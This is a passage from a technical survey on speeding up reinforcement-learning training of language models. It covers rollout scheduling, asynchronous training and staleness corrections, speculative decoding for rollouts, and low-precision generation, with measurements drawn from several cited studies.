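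These gains include the effect of speculative decoding. Qin and colleagues separated the contributions of the parts by adding them one at a time and measuring a single step. The last two rows of the table show the results of applying the step-speedup formula to these measurements, using each workload's measured generation share.

| | Moonlight | Qwen2-VL-72B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation speedup from splitting and moving rollouts | 1.41× | 1.42× | 1.16× |
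| With length estimates added | 1.47× | 1.56× | 1.27× |
| With speculative decoding added | 1.90× | 2.04× | 1.53× |
| Whole step, scheduling only | 1.37× | 1.29× | 1.23× |
| Whole step, everything | 1.66× | 1.47× | 1.43× |

Scheduling alone would therefore let a cluster run about 23% to 37% more of these experiments.

Splitting the rollouts gives most of the throughput gain from scheduling, but the length estimates do more to shorten the tail. For Qwen2-VL-72B, splitting alone reduced the tail by 21%, and splitting with the estimates reduced it by 89%. A scheduler given the true lengths reduced it by 99%, but throughput was only about 4% higher than with the estimates. Knowing the lengths is not enough if the scheduler can't move rollouts. Qin and colleagues also gave the true lengths to StreamRL's scheduling method, which keeps each group together. It was faster than veRL on the two smaller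 models but 1% to 6% slower on Kimi K2.

Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReFlow* that Seer depends on groups of similar rollouts and doesn't suit methods such as PPO, an older RL algorithm that can work with one rollout per prompt. They also argue that length is a poor guide to duration when an agent spends much of its time waiting for tools, but they did not test Seer. Measurements by Zhou and colleagues in *APRIL* support Seer's assumption that rollouts of the same prompt have similar lengths, at least for mathematics. With GRPO, the standard deviation of length was typically below 1,500 tokens among rollouts of one prompt, compared with 4,000 to 4,500 across a batch.

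### Postponing the long prompts

RollPacker also keeps training synchronous, but it collects the prompts with long answers and runs them together in a separate step. If every step in the earlier example has one long rollout, twelve steps take at least 1,200 seconds. With all twelve long rollouts in one 300-second step, the other eleven steps would take 60 seconds each, for a total of 960 seconds.

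The scheduler has no advance information about which prompts will get long responses, so it starts more prompts and responses than it needs and keeps those that finish first. In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, a step needs 128 prompts with 8 responses each. A *short round* starts 160 prompts with 10 responses each. A prompt is complete when 8 of its responses have finished, and the round ends when 128 prompts are complete. The other 32 prompts go into a queue. After four short rounds the queue holds 128 prompts, and a *long round* generates their responses from the beginning with the current weights, with no extra prompts or responses.

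RollPacker trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters 2.03, 2.22 and 2.56 times as fast as veRL, with response limits of 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens respectively. These speedups are for the whole training step, so they are not directly comparable with Seer's generation speedups. Postponing long prompts alone gave speedups of 1.30×, 1.48× and 2.21×. For the smallest model, most of the remaining gain came from scoring rollouts while others were still running. Gao and colleagues also compared RollPacker with another system, RLHFuse, after adding the same overlapping of stages to it. RollPacker was only 1.14× as fast for the 7-billion-parameter model but 2.24× as fast for the largest. Postponing long prompts therefore helps most when the length limit is high.

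The number of extra prompts needs tuning because each postponed prompt brings the next long round closer. With the 32,000-token limit, starting 25% more prompts, without extra responses, cut the average generation time from 673 to 259 seconds, while starting 50% more prompts cut it only to 279 seconds. Starting 25% more of both prompts and responses cut it to 170 seconds.

Gao and colleagues' method affects which responses are used for training, although they describe it as changing only the order of the samples. Every prompt is eventually used, but a short round drops the two slowest of every ten responses and doesn't replace them. If long responses to a prompt are correct more or less often than short ones, dropping them changes the group's mean reward and therefore every advantage calculated from it. In their tests, validation scores stayed close to veRL's over about 80 steps, so any effect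 was small there. An experiment on response length would be more susceptible to it.

### Carrying unfinished rollouts into the next step

APRIL also starts more rollouts than it needs, but it keeps the unfinished text. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, each step needs 256 rollouts (8 for each of 32 prompts), and the system starts 512. When 32 prompts have all 8 of their rollouts, generation stops and training begins. The unfinished rollouts, called *partial rollouts*, continue in the next step before any new ones start, so their later tokens come from newer weights than their earlier ones.

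On eight AMD MI300 GPUs, throughput rose by 22.5% on average across two models, three datasets and two RL algorithms. The gain was about 31% to 37% with GRPO but only 9% to 11% with DAPO, a GRPO variant. About 40% of the tokens in a typical step were generated with earlier weights, and no rollout took more than five versions of the policy to finish.

With partial rollouts, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose by an average of 2.1 percentage points over the twelve pairs of runs. Most of this came from two pairs, which gained 8.2 and 12.8 points. The other ten gained an average of 0.4 points, and in four of them accuracy fell, by up to 1.6 points. Zhou and colleagues report that in several baseline runs, responses suddenly grew to the length limit late in training and scores dropped, which may explain the two large gains. The remaining differences are small enough to be chance,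 so the results suggest that partial rollouts did no harm in these runs, but they give little reason to expect a benefit.

Qin and colleagues got a worse result when they tested the same method with APRIL's settings. On Qwen2-VL-72B, Seer's throughput was 43% higher, partly because doubling the number of rollouts caused more preemptions. When they trained Moonlight for 100 steps, partial rollouts fell behind synchronous training after about 50 steps and stayed behind, while Seer's reward curve matched veRL's. They attribute the lag to a bias towards short rollouts, which finish sooner and so reach training first.

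The two studies allowed very different response lengths. Zhou and colleagues set a limit of 16,384 tokens, whereas Moonlight's limit was 65,536 and its average response had about 22,000. The bias should also weaken over time because the postponed rollouts eventually reach training, but it can persist if responses keep getting longer. Qin and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, and each curve comes from a single run. Even so, the gap is a good reason to test partial rollouts at the intended response length before relying on them.

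### Asynchronous training

Asynchronous training goes further by letting generation continue past the end of a step. Finished rollouts enter a queue, and the trainer takes a batch whenever enough are ready. A long rollout then doesn't delay any others, except those in its own group if the algorithm needs the whole group.

Staleness builds up both while a rollout is running and while it waits for training, a distinction that *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) uses to control the two parts separately. For a system in which rollouts finish with the weights they started with, Chikhi and colleagues estimate the total as

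staleness ≈ Q + (T_refresh + T_gen) / T_train

Here Q is the number of training batches already in the queue, T_refresh is the time to save, convert and load new weights, T_gen is the generation time, and T_train is the time for one training step. With an empty queue, 30 seconds for refreshing, 150 for generation and 60 for training, a rollout is about 3 updates old when the trainer uses it. If a new recipe doubles the generation time, staleness rises to 5.5 updates, so a comparison of the two recipes would also compare two levels of staleness.

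A synchronous step ends sooner when the longest rollouts start first, but an asynchronous trainer needs rollouts to arrive at a steady rate. When Chikhi and colleagues sorted prompts from short to long, the heaviest group of batches had almost ten times as many tokens as the lightest. The queue filled early in the run, which made rollouts staler, and later ran low. They then put prompts of similar length in the same batch but alternated short and long batches, which reduced the ratio to 1.4. In full training runs, this scheduling cut the mean step time from 238 to 212 seconds.

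DeepSeek had a similar problem with the supply of rollouts for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. It first started some extra batches and then added a whole batch after every update, but this made the training metrics oscillate severely. It next tried starting a new prompt whenever a group finished, but each group had to wait for its longest rollouts. The final design starts the next prompt once as many rollouts have finished, across all groups, as that prompt needs, which keeps the number of running rollouts steady. When training interrupts a rollout, the system saves its KV cache and later resumes from it with the new weights. DeepSeek trains this way for nearly all of its RL tasks and reports a substantial improvement in rollout efficiency, but gives no figure.

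Asynchronous training alone does not keep every GPU busy. Tian and colleagues measured veRL's asynchronous mode with an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs and found the trainer idle for 56% of each step. Their own system, ReFlow, reduced the idle time to 16% by letting the trainer fill up to half of a batch with rollouts it had already used, at half weight. They report 1.19 to 2.06 times the training throughput of other systems on mathematics problems, but this throughput includes reused tokens, so it overstates the gain in new data. Their plots of reward against elapsed time are better evidence, and they show ReFlow reaching similar rewards earlier. Reusing a fixed share of the previous step's rollouts without ReFlow's controls slowed learning and led to a lower final score.

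### Does staleness harm the policy?

Qin and colleagues give three reasons for strict synchronous training. It is reproducible, whereas in an asynchronous run the timing of the machines affects which rollouts end up in which batch. It is more stable, because the data comes from the current policy, as the algorithm assumes. It also has no bias towards short rollouts.

The opposing view is that a bounded amount of staleness does little harm if the training algorithm corrects for it. The correction acts on each token's probability ratio r. Ordinary clipping leaves some extreme ratios alone, so a token from a bad rollout with an r of 10 still gets ten times the normal weight in the update. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (SAO), a method used to train the open model GLM-5.2, instead drops every token whose ratio is outside a fixed range (0.7 to 6 in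 the mathematics experiments).

With a 30-billion-parameter model, standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps of asynchronous training. GRPO with SAO's rule remained stable and scored 93.5% on the AIME 2025 competition, compared with 84.2% for standard GRPO just before its collapse. The full SAO method reached 97.3% and trained stably for about 1,000 steps. It uses one rollout per prompt, so no rollout gets older while waiting for the rest of its group. However, it needs a critic, which GRPO does not, and updates it twice for every policy update. These results show that SAO's rule prevents collapse, but without a synchronous run for comparison, they do not show that stale data is harmless.

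*COPC* (2026) corrects both the weight of each stale sample and its advantage estimate, and reports that the best setting for one correction depends on the other. Its accuracy was 2.0 to 2.8 points above the strongest asynchronous baseline on mathematics with tools and on search. The gains persisted when rollouts were 64 updates old, and training was 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO. This is the strongest evidence that corrections can handle even large staleness. It also suggests that the divergence in the PipelineRL experiments, where the trainer made 64 updates from each batch, reflects a limit of that algorithm rather than of stale data in general.

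At low staleness, direct comparisons with synchronous training are mostly reassuring, but the runs were short. Chikhi and colleagues found no visible loss from using rollouts about 3.3 updates old, but trained for only 30 steps. Tian and colleagues found similar rewards for synchronous training and ReFlow, which allows rollouts to be one update old, but measured them on the training tasks. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* reports that its method reached its best average accuracy on six benchmarks sooner than both synchronous and ordinary asynchronous training.

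Correcting for stale probabilities doesn't remove the bias towards short rollouts. To reduce that bias, DeepSeek limits the number of running rollouts from each dataset and can discard short rollouts that return early at the start of a run. It handles staleness separately, by limiting how much old data a batch may contain and ignoring tokens that are too old.

On this evidence, asynchronous training is safe enough for many runs if staleness is bounded and suitably corrected, but GRPO without that correction is too risky. The evidence is less clear on whether asynchronous training preserves small differences between recipes, which matters more for experiments than for producing one good model.

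### Choosing a schedule and noticing failure

For experiments that compare algorithms, reward functions or response lengths, synchronous training with a better scheduler is the safer choice. Seer suits long reasoning with groups of rollouts, especially when memory is short, but it needs a fast network and a shared cache. Postponing long prompts needs less infrastructure and works well when a few prompts cause most of the delay. Partial rollouts are a modest change to a synchronous system and suit rollouts of moderate length when there is memory to spare.

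Asynchronous training is the better choice for agents whose rollouts differ greatly in duration, and for long runs meant to produce a good model. Its speed should be compared with that of a well-scheduled synchronous system. If asynchronous training is 1.7 times as fast as an ordinary synchronous run, and better scheduling makes the synchronous run 1.37 times as fast, each asynchronous rollout must improve the policy at least 81% as much as a synchronous one for asynchronous training to match the better-scheduled system. When a team compares two recipes, it should set the same staleness limit for both and log the actual staleness of each run.

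Several failures are visible in the logs before the final score drops:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Many preemptions while the KV cache is full | Too many rollouts running at once | Admit fewer, or use more GPUs per copy of the model |
| Training metrics that swing up and down | New prompts arriving in large blocks | Start prompts one at a time as rollouts finish |
| Rollouts used for training are shorter than those of a synchronous run | Bias towards rollouts that finish early | Limit each dataset's running rollouts, or discard early short ones |
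| A queue that keeps growing | Generation outpacing training | Pause new rollouts, or move GPUs to training |
| Almost no clipped tokens although rollouts are stale | A correction that lets extreme ratios through | Drop tokens on both sides of a fixed range |

The last sign comes from the SAO experiments, in which another algorithm, VAPO, clipped almost nothing and collapsed after about 90 steps.

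A short trial can miss all of these effects on learning. Partial rollouts fell behind in Qin and colleagues' test after about 50 steps, and standard GRPO collapsed after about 160. SAO and the corrected GRPO looked alike until about step 400. A team that changes its schedule should therefore do at least one synchronous reference run as long as its real experiments. It should compare scores on held-out tasks both at equal steps and at equal GPU-hours.

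## Speculative decoding for rollouts

A synchronous step can't end until its longest rollout finishes, however well the scheduler fills its batches. Ordinary decoding adds only one token to that rollout per pass through the model, while speculative decoding can add several by using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. The rollouts still come from the policy's own distribution, so the policy should learn as much from each one as before.

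### One cycle of drafting and checking

The method comes from *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023). One cycle works like this:

1. A cheap source, the *draft*, proposes the next k tokens. The draft can be a small model, an extra layer attached to the policy, or text copied from another rollout.
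2. The policy processes all k tokens in one pass, as it would process a prompt, and computes its own probabilities at every position.
3. The engine goes through the proposed tokens from left to right. If the policy gives a token x the probability p(x) and the draft gave it q(x), the engine accepts it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, the engine discards the rest of the proposal. It draws a replacement token with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q).
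5. If the engine accepts all k tokens, it draws one more from the policy's probabilities for the next position, which the same pass has already computed.

A cycle therefore produces at least one token and at most k + 1. The average is the *acceptance length*.

### Why the output distribution stays the same

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while the draft gives them 0.4 and 0.6.

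The draft proposes A 40% of the time, and the engine always accepts it because 0.7/0.4 is greater than 1. The draft proposes B the other 60% of the time, and the engine accepts it with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. So the engine accepts B in 30% of cycles and rejects and replaces it in another 30%. The difference p − q is 0.3 for A and negative for B, so the replacement is always A. A therefore appears with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, exactly as if the policy had generated the token alone.

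*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* proves the general case by adding the probabilities of the two ways a token x can be output. If p is the target model's distribution and q is the draft model's, x appears as an accepted proposal with probability min(p(x), q(x)) and as a replacement with probability p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). These add up to p(x) for any draft model, so a bad one slows generation but doesn't change the output distribution.

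If the engine instead drew replacements from the policy's ordinary distribution, A would appear with probability 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.61. This might not matter much for a chat service, but on-policy RL assumes that the rollouts come from the policy it is updating, and the update would treat a token that appeared 61% of the time as one that appeared 70% of the time. With the correct replacement rule, speculation raises throughput without changing effectiveness. Iso and colleagues add that the training system must compute log-probabilities and the policy loss from the policy, not the draft.

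The rule also works at any sampling temperature, as long as the engine adjusts the probabilities before applying it. But the guarantee holds only "in exact arithmetic" (*Meet the Future Halfway*, 2026). Processing several tokens in one pass can round differently from processing them one at a time, and a tiny difference can change which token comes next. In *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026) compared outputs with and without speculation on 1,190 prompts, using a model that drafts for itself. Only 45% of the outputs matched token for token with 16-bit numbers, but all of them did with 32-bit numbers. They found no systematic loss of quality on downstream tasks, so the mismatches look like harmless rounding. Comparing scores and token probabilities is therefore a better way to check a system than comparing texts,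 which can differ even when the system is correct.

### What a cycle costs

Let a be the acceptance length, T_decode the time for an ordinary decoding pass, T_draft the time to draft one token, and T_check the time for the policy to check the whole proposal. Then

decoding speedup = a × T_decode / (k × T_draft + T_check)

*EfficientRollout* reports that for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with a small trained draft model and k = 3, an ordinary pass took 10.45 milliseconds, drafting one token took 0.82 and checking took 14.27. A cycle of three drafted tokens and one check therefore took as long as 1.6 ordinary passes, so speculation would slow decoding if the acceptance length were below 1.6.

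Checking proposed tokens adds little time only while the GPU has spare arithmetic capacity. At the H100's ratio of about 295 operations per byte fetched, a pass over 295 tokens ideally takes about as long as a pass over one. Ordinary decoding reaches that limit with 295 rollouts in the batch, but speculation reaches it with 74 rollouts at k = 3 and 37 at k = 7. The limit is higher for long rollouts because each pass must also fetch their KV caches. Beyond the limit, every proposed token adds time, whether or not the engine accepts it.

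Longer drafts also bring less and less. If the engine accepts each token with probability α, independently of the others, then

a = (1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.7, as in the two-token example, three proposed tokens give an acceptance length of 2.53, and seven give 3.14. Drafting and checking the four extra tokens in every cycle raises the acceptance length by 0.61 tokens.

Because the batch shrinks as rollouts finish, speculation can be harmful at the beginning of the generation stage and very useful at the end.

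### NVIDIA's measurements

Iso and colleagues built speculative decoding into NeMo RL, NVIDIA's training framework, and tested it on the two synchronous Qwen3-8B runs whose step times appeared earlier. One run started from the base model and the other from the reasoning model. The draft was an EAGLE-3 head, a small network that predicts tokens from the policy's internal activations. They trained it on the policy's responses to the training prompts before RL, kept it fixed during RL, and set k to 3.

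| | Base model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance length | 3.32 | 2.77 |
| Generation time per step | 100.0 → 56.6 s (1.77×) | 133.6 → 87.0 s (1.54×) |
| Whole step | 151.2 → 107.5 s (1.41×) | 185.3 → 137.4 s (1.35×) |
| Accuracy on AIME 2024 over the run | about 3% → 33% | about 60% → 70% |

The accuracy curves with and without speculation overlapped closely in both settings. The proof gives good reason to expect this, so the curves mainly show that the implementation was correct. With the shorter step, the cluster of 256 GB200s in the earlier example can run about 193 experiments a month instead of 137, at 1,000 steps each.

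Longer drafts reduced the speedup. Dividing the acceptance length by the speedup gives the approximate time a cycle takes, measured in ordinary passes, and the table shows how fast that time rose with draft length.

| Run | k | Acceptance length | Generation speedup | Cost of a cycle in ordinary passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 | 3.32 | 1.77× | 1.9 |
| Base model | 5 | 4.35 | 1.44× | 3.0 |
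| Base model | 7 | 5.06 | 1.21× | 4.2 |
| Reasoning model | 3 | 2.77 | 1.53× | 1.8 |
| Reasoning model | 5 | 3.23 | 0.84× | 3.8 |
| Reasoning model | 7 | 3.48 | 0.71× | 4.9 |

With the reasoning model, generation was slower with drafts of five or seven tokens than without speculation, although the engine accepted more tokens per cycle.

The draft's training data mattered almost as much. A head trained on general chat data reached a speedup of only 1.51× with the base model and 1.19× with the reasoning model. By the step-speedup formula, 1.19× makes the reasoning model's step only 1.13× faster.

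Iso and colleagues also tried updating the head during RL, using activations that the training engine had already computed. This raised the chat-trained head's speedups to 1.63× and 1.26×, still below those of the head trained on the right data. Updating barely changed that head's speedups, which went from 1.77× to 1.78× and from 1.53× to 1.52×. They regard online updating as a safeguard against a poorly matched draft.

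In the asynchronous run, where most generation already overlapped with training, step time fell from 75.0 to 60.5 seconds, a 1.24× speedup. The learning curves again stayed similar.

### The projection for a larger model

The abstract of the NVIDIA study also gives a projected 2.5× end-to-end speedup for a model with 235 billion parameters. Iso and colleagues used a proprietary performance simulator to model 2,048 GB200s running asynchronously, with rollouts up to two updates old. They assumed five drafted tokens and an acceptance length of 4, which gave 3.5× faster rollouts. They describe such figures as envelopes of what is possible, excluding the overheads of current software.

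Speedups in practice will probably be smaller than simulated ones. For Qwen3-8B, the simulator gave rollout speedups of about 2.8× to 3.2× under the same assumptions. The measured run on the base model with five drafted tokens had a slightly higher acceptance length than the simulation, 4.35, but its speedup was only 1.44×. The simulated and real runs also differed in numerical precision and batch size, but the gap is large.

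The end-to-end speedup also depends on the share of step time spent on generation. A rollout speedup of 3.5× and a step speedup of 2.5× together imply a share of 84%. In the same study's simulation of synchronous training on 512 GPUs, a rollout speedup of 4.07× gave an end-to-end speedup of only 1.96×, which implies a share of about 65%. At that share, a rollout speedup of 3.5× would give a step speedup of 1.87×.

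*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a Shanghai AI Laboratory report on a family of scientific models with up to 397 billion parameters, gives speedups from real large-scale training of about 2× for rollout generation and 1.7× for the whole RL pipeline. The two figures are consistent if generation originally took about 82% of the pipeline's time. The report doesn't break them down by model or task, so they are weaker evidence than NVIDIA's stage-by-stage timings, but they show that gains of this size are possible outside a small test.

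### Trained heads

The Intern-S2-Preview team trained its draft model continuously during RL, on rollouts from the latest policy, to predict four future tokens. The chance that the engine accepts a proposed token equals the overlap between the draft's and the policy's distributions, the sum of min(p, q) over the vocabulary, which was 0.7 in the two-token example. At first, training mostly minimizes a standard measure of the difference between the distributions, because that gives smooth gradients while the draft is poor. As acceptance improves, training shifts towards maximizing the overlap directly. The acceptance rate kept rising during RL even as the policy changed.

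Online training was central to this system but barely helped NVIDIA's well-matched head. This may be because of differences in how far the policy moved and how varied the tasks were, since NVIDIA trained only on mathematics. *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* (2026) also reports that a fixed draft loses alignment with the policy and that adapting it recovers the speedup. Gholipour and colleagues find that acceptance falls most when the policy changes quickly, as it does early in training or after large updates, and that asynchronous training has a similar effect.

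Models pretrained with multi-token prediction (MTP) learn to predict more than the next token, and the extra head this requires can later serve as the draft model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes using an MTP head this way in asynchronous RL with rollouts one update old. Drafts of five tokens worked better than drafts of three or seven and made generation 1.46× as fast, with the slowest rollouts benefiting most.

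A draft head trained on other data may work much less well. *EfficientRollout* tested EAGLE-3 heads trained on general text, with online updating, on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Generation time fell by 0.6% and 8.9% on two of them but rose by 36.7% on the third, Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's average acceptance length was 2.0, above the break-even point of about 1.6. But in the first five steps, it was 2.3 for the first 512 tokens of a response and only 1.2 to 1.3 after the first thousand. Drafting was therefore below break-even in the later part of long rollouts, which determine when the step ends.

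The same paper also tested public heads in NVIDIA's own framework, where only one of the EAGLE-3 heads consistently reduced generation time, by about 7.7%. NVIDIA's 1.5× to 1.8× speedup therefore applies to a head trained on the right responses, and a team without one will probably need to spend time training one.

### Text from the same group

The scheduler Seer needs no trained draft model because it drafts by copying text from other rollouts of the same prompt. Each prompt's group of rollouts has a suffix tree, an index used to find earlier occurrences of the latest few tokens and the text that followed them. A central server collects new text from all copies of the policy and sends the updated indexes back, so a rollout can use text that another server generated moments before.

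Qin and colleagues simulated copying draft text from other rollouts in the same group, using 20 groups from the Qwen2-VL-72B workload. When a rollout could copy only from itself, the acceptance length was 1.70. Letting it also copy from one other rollout raised this to 2.04, from five to 2.32, and from fifteen to 2.53. With fifteen other rollouts and up to four alternative continuations proposed at each branch, it reached 2.85. The last rollouts in a group have the most text to copy from, and they run when the batch is small and checking the copied text adds little time.

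In a real RL step without Seer's scheduling, this method increased throughput by 26% on Moonlight, 38% on Qwen2-VL-72B and 25% on Kimi K2. Qin and colleagues also tried a separate 7-billion-parameter draft model on Qwen2-VL-72B. Its acceptance length was 2.19, compared with 2.15 for this method, but throughput rose by only 6% because the draft model took so long to run.

### Past rollouts of the same prompt

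Many RL runs go through the same prompts several times. *NgramRL* (Pandey, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses each prompt's recent rollouts to build a table of short token sequences, called n-grams, and what followed them. In one database-query example from early in training, two answers to the same prompt from successive passes through the data shared 50% of their text. In another example, from late in the run, the two answers were identical.

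With drafts of 16 tokens, the acceptance length over the last 30% of training was between 3.60 and 7.77, depending on the model and task. Copying only from the current text gave acceptance lengths of 1.11 to 1.49. The method doesn't help on the first pass through the prompts, when the tables are empty, and Pandey and colleagues trained for 15 passes. Using very old rollouts can also make drafts less accurate, because the policy has since changed.

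N-gram drafts slowed NVIDIA's runs because each cycle added more time than the accepted tokens saved. Iso and colleagues measured acceptance lengths of 2.47 and 2.05, but generation times rose from 100.0 to 140.2 seconds and from 133.6 to 262.9 seconds, so each cycle took as long as 3.5 to 4 ordinary passes. If a cycle took as long as 3.5 passes, an acceptance length of 7.77 would make generation 2.2× as fast, while 3.60 would barely break even. NgramRL does better mainly because recent answers to the same prompt, especially short and formulaic ones, predict the next answer much better than the usual sources do.

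Some of the overhead was probably on the CPU as well. Pandey and colleagues found that in their first version the GPU was idle for about 29% of each cycle, mostly because of synchronization and scheduling. They now prepare drafts for the likely outcomes of a check while the check is still running, which made database-query rollouts with Qwen3-8B 1.38× as fast. However, that speedup is relative to NgramRL's own slower version, and they report no running time for ordinary decoding.

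*SRT* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports running times for a similar method, which copies from rollouts still in progress as well as past ones. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, generation was 2.07× as fast with PPO, 2.06× with GRPO, 1.40× with DAPO and 1.71× in a task with tool calls. Whole steps were 1.19× to 1.64× as fast. Ordinary n-gram drafts ranged from slightly slower than plain decoding to 9% faster. Drafting from past rollouts therefore also reduced running time, though the model was small.

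Qin and colleagues note that most training of leading models uses different prompts in each step, which leaves no past rollouts to copy. Some systems that reuse old rollouts also do not follow the acceptance rule. *EfficientRollout* tested one, Spec-RL, which does not draw replacements from the corrected distribution and, in its best setting, accepts tokens more leniently than the rule allows. Even so, Spec-RL increased generation time by 2% to 5%. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reused only 29 tokens of an average 661-token response.

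Systems can also generate rollouts early to use as drafts. Chang and colleagues propose letting GPUs that are idle at the end of a step generate responses to upcoming prompts, and using that text only for drafting. *BubbleSpec* (2026) takes the same approach. This uses the idle time without training on stale data.

### A compressed copy of the policy

At every RL step, *EfficientRollout* makes a draft model by rounding most of the policy's new weights to 4-bit numbers, which takes 1.3 to 2.6 seconds for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The draft therefore never lags behind the policy and needs no training. The full-precision policy still checks every token and overwrites the draft's entries in the shared KV cache, so the rounding doesn't affect the rollouts' distribution.

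The engine accepted 95% to 98% of the drafted tokens. Acceptance improved during training because the policy's next-token probabilities became more concentrated, so rounding changed the chosen token less often. The system lengthens the drafts as acceptance rises, from 5 tokens up to 11.

The compressed copy drafts accurately but slowly, because it still runs through every layer. On Qwen2.5-7B with k = 7, its acceptance length was 7.5, more than twice that of NVIDIA's head, but generation was only 1.25× as fast as ordinary decoding because each cycle took about as long as six ordinary passes. Acceptance length alone therefore can't be used to compare the speed of different kinds of draft.

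The full system turns speculation off while the batch is large. The team measures each model's speed on its hardware once and reuses the results across runs. A formula uses these measurements to predict, at each point during generation, whether speculation will save time. Speculation was off for only the first 6% to 11% of decoding passes. On Qwen2.5-14B, leaving speculation on throughout increased generation time by 3.8%, whereas the full system, which also adapts the draft length, reduced it by 17.1%.

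Across the three models, the full system made generation 1.13× to 1.32× as fast and whole steps 1.08× to 1.18× as fast. With a lower sampling temperature and a limit of 16,000 tokens instead of 8,000, generation on Qwen2.5-7B was 1.67× as fast and the whole step 1.52× as fast. The tail was longer with these settings, and the draft was right more often. In three pairs of runs with different seeds, final accuracy averaged 73.2% without speculation and 73.3% with it, which is better evidence that speculation left learning unchanged than a single pair of curves would be.

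### Choosing a setup

| Draft | Models tested | Generation speedup over plain decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Head trained on the policy's responses (Iso and colleagues) | 8B | 1.54–1.77× |
| Head trained during RL (*Intern-S2-Preview*) | up to 397B | about 2× |
| Built-in MTP head (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*) | one large model | 1.46× |
| Text from the same group (Qin and colleagues) | three, up to Kimi K2 | 1.25–1.38× |
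| Past and current rollouts of the prompt (Chang and colleagues) | 1.5B | 1.40–2.07× |
| 4-bit copy of the policy (*EfficientRollout*) | 7B to 14B | 1.13–1.32× |

The baselines and tasks differ too much for the table to rank the methods. It does suggest that a team should plan for generation to become about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast, and treat anything higher as something to prove on its own workload. The decisions are best made in this order:

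1. Decide whether to speculate at the batch sizes that actually occur. Time an ordinary pass, a draft and a checking pass at several batch sizes and text lengths. Speculation pays only where the acceptance length exceeds (k × T_draft + T_check) / T_decode. If the batch stays full for nearly the whole stage, there may be little to gain.
2. Choose the draft. A built-in head is the easiest to try. Without one, a head trained on the policy's responses to the training prompts has the best measured results, and online updating is worth adding for long or varied runs. Copying within groups avoids training altogether. Past rollouts suit short, regular outputs and prompts that recur many times. A 4-bit copy suits long tails, if there is memory for a second set of weights.
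3. Choose k by generation time. Three is a sensible start for a trained head, but Nemotron's best value was five, and a 4-bit copy can use more.
4. Decide when to switch speculation off. Seer recalculates the draft length as the batch changes and sets it to zero when the batch is too large. A simpler system can start each step with ordinary decoding and switch to speculation once enough rollouts have finished.

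Speculative decoding is most clearly failing when acceptance length rises but throughput falls, as happened when NVIDIA lengthened its drafts. A dashboard that shows only acceptance would make this look like an improvement. The team should plot tokens per second alongside acceptance, repeat a few steps with speculation off, and record acceptance separately for the early and late parts of long rollouts, where Llama's draft failed.

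## Generating rollouts in low precision

Storing a model's numbers in fewer bits also makes decoding faster. Unlike speculative decoding, it changes the token probabilities, so the rollouts come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained. The speedup is useful only if that difference stays small or the training algorithm can correct for it.

### What the formats store

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its magnitude, and a mantissa that holds its significant digits. Most RL runs use BF16, a 16-bit format with 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. The usual 8-bit format, FP8 E4M3, has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and its largest value is 448. The 4-bit format E2M1 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. The number 1.30 rounds to 1.297 in BF16 (a 0.2% error), 1.25 in E4M3 (4%) and 1.5 in E2M1 (15%).

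To make good use of such a narrow range, *quantization* (conversion to a low-precision format) first divides each group of numbers by a shared scale:

scale = largest absolute value in the group / largest value the format can represent

A single outlier therefore affects its whole group. If the largest magnitude in an E2M1 group is 60, the scale is 10 and every number below 2.5 in magnitude rounds to zero. Smaller groups limit this effect but need more scales. Blockwise FP8 uses one scale for each block of 128 × 128 weights. MXFP8, which NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs support directly, uses one power-of-two scale for every 32 numbers, for a total of 8.25 bits per number. NVFP4, a 4-bit Blackwell format, uses one scale for every 16 numbers, for a total of 4.5 bits per number.

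An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 8 GB in FP8 instead of 16 GB, so an H100 can read its weights in 2.4 milliseconds instead of 4.8. The gain is smaller when the KV caches are large. In the earlier example of thirty rollouts near full length, 8-bit weights reduce the data read per pass only from 80 to 72 GB. Storing the cache in 8 bits too reduces it to 40 GB and makes room on the GPU for about 67 such rollouts instead of 30.

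Low precision also speeds up arithmetic. Recent GPUs multiply 8-bit numbers at twice the peak rate of 16-bit numbers, and Blackwell GPUs can double that rate again with 4-bit numbers. To use these rates, the engine has to quantize the *activations* (the values that pass between layers) as well as the weights.

### Measuring and correcting the mismatch

The *sampler* is the policy as the serving engine computes it, and the *learner* is the policy as the training engine computes it. The *train-inference mismatch* is the difference between the probabilities they assign to the same tokens. Unlike staleness, it does not come from a difference in the weights. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, estimated from the tokens that the sampler generated:

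KL ≈ average of [log π_sampler(token) − log π_learner(token)]

If the sampler gives two tokens probabilities of 50% each and the learner gives them 45% and 55%, the KL divergence is 0.005. Zhang (2026), in *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell*, measured a KL divergence of about 0.0007 for Qwen3-8B when both the sampler and the learner used BF16, and about 0.007 to 0.008 with an 8-bit learner.

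*Truncated importance sampling* (TIS) corrects for the mismatch by multiplying each token's contribution to the update by a weight:

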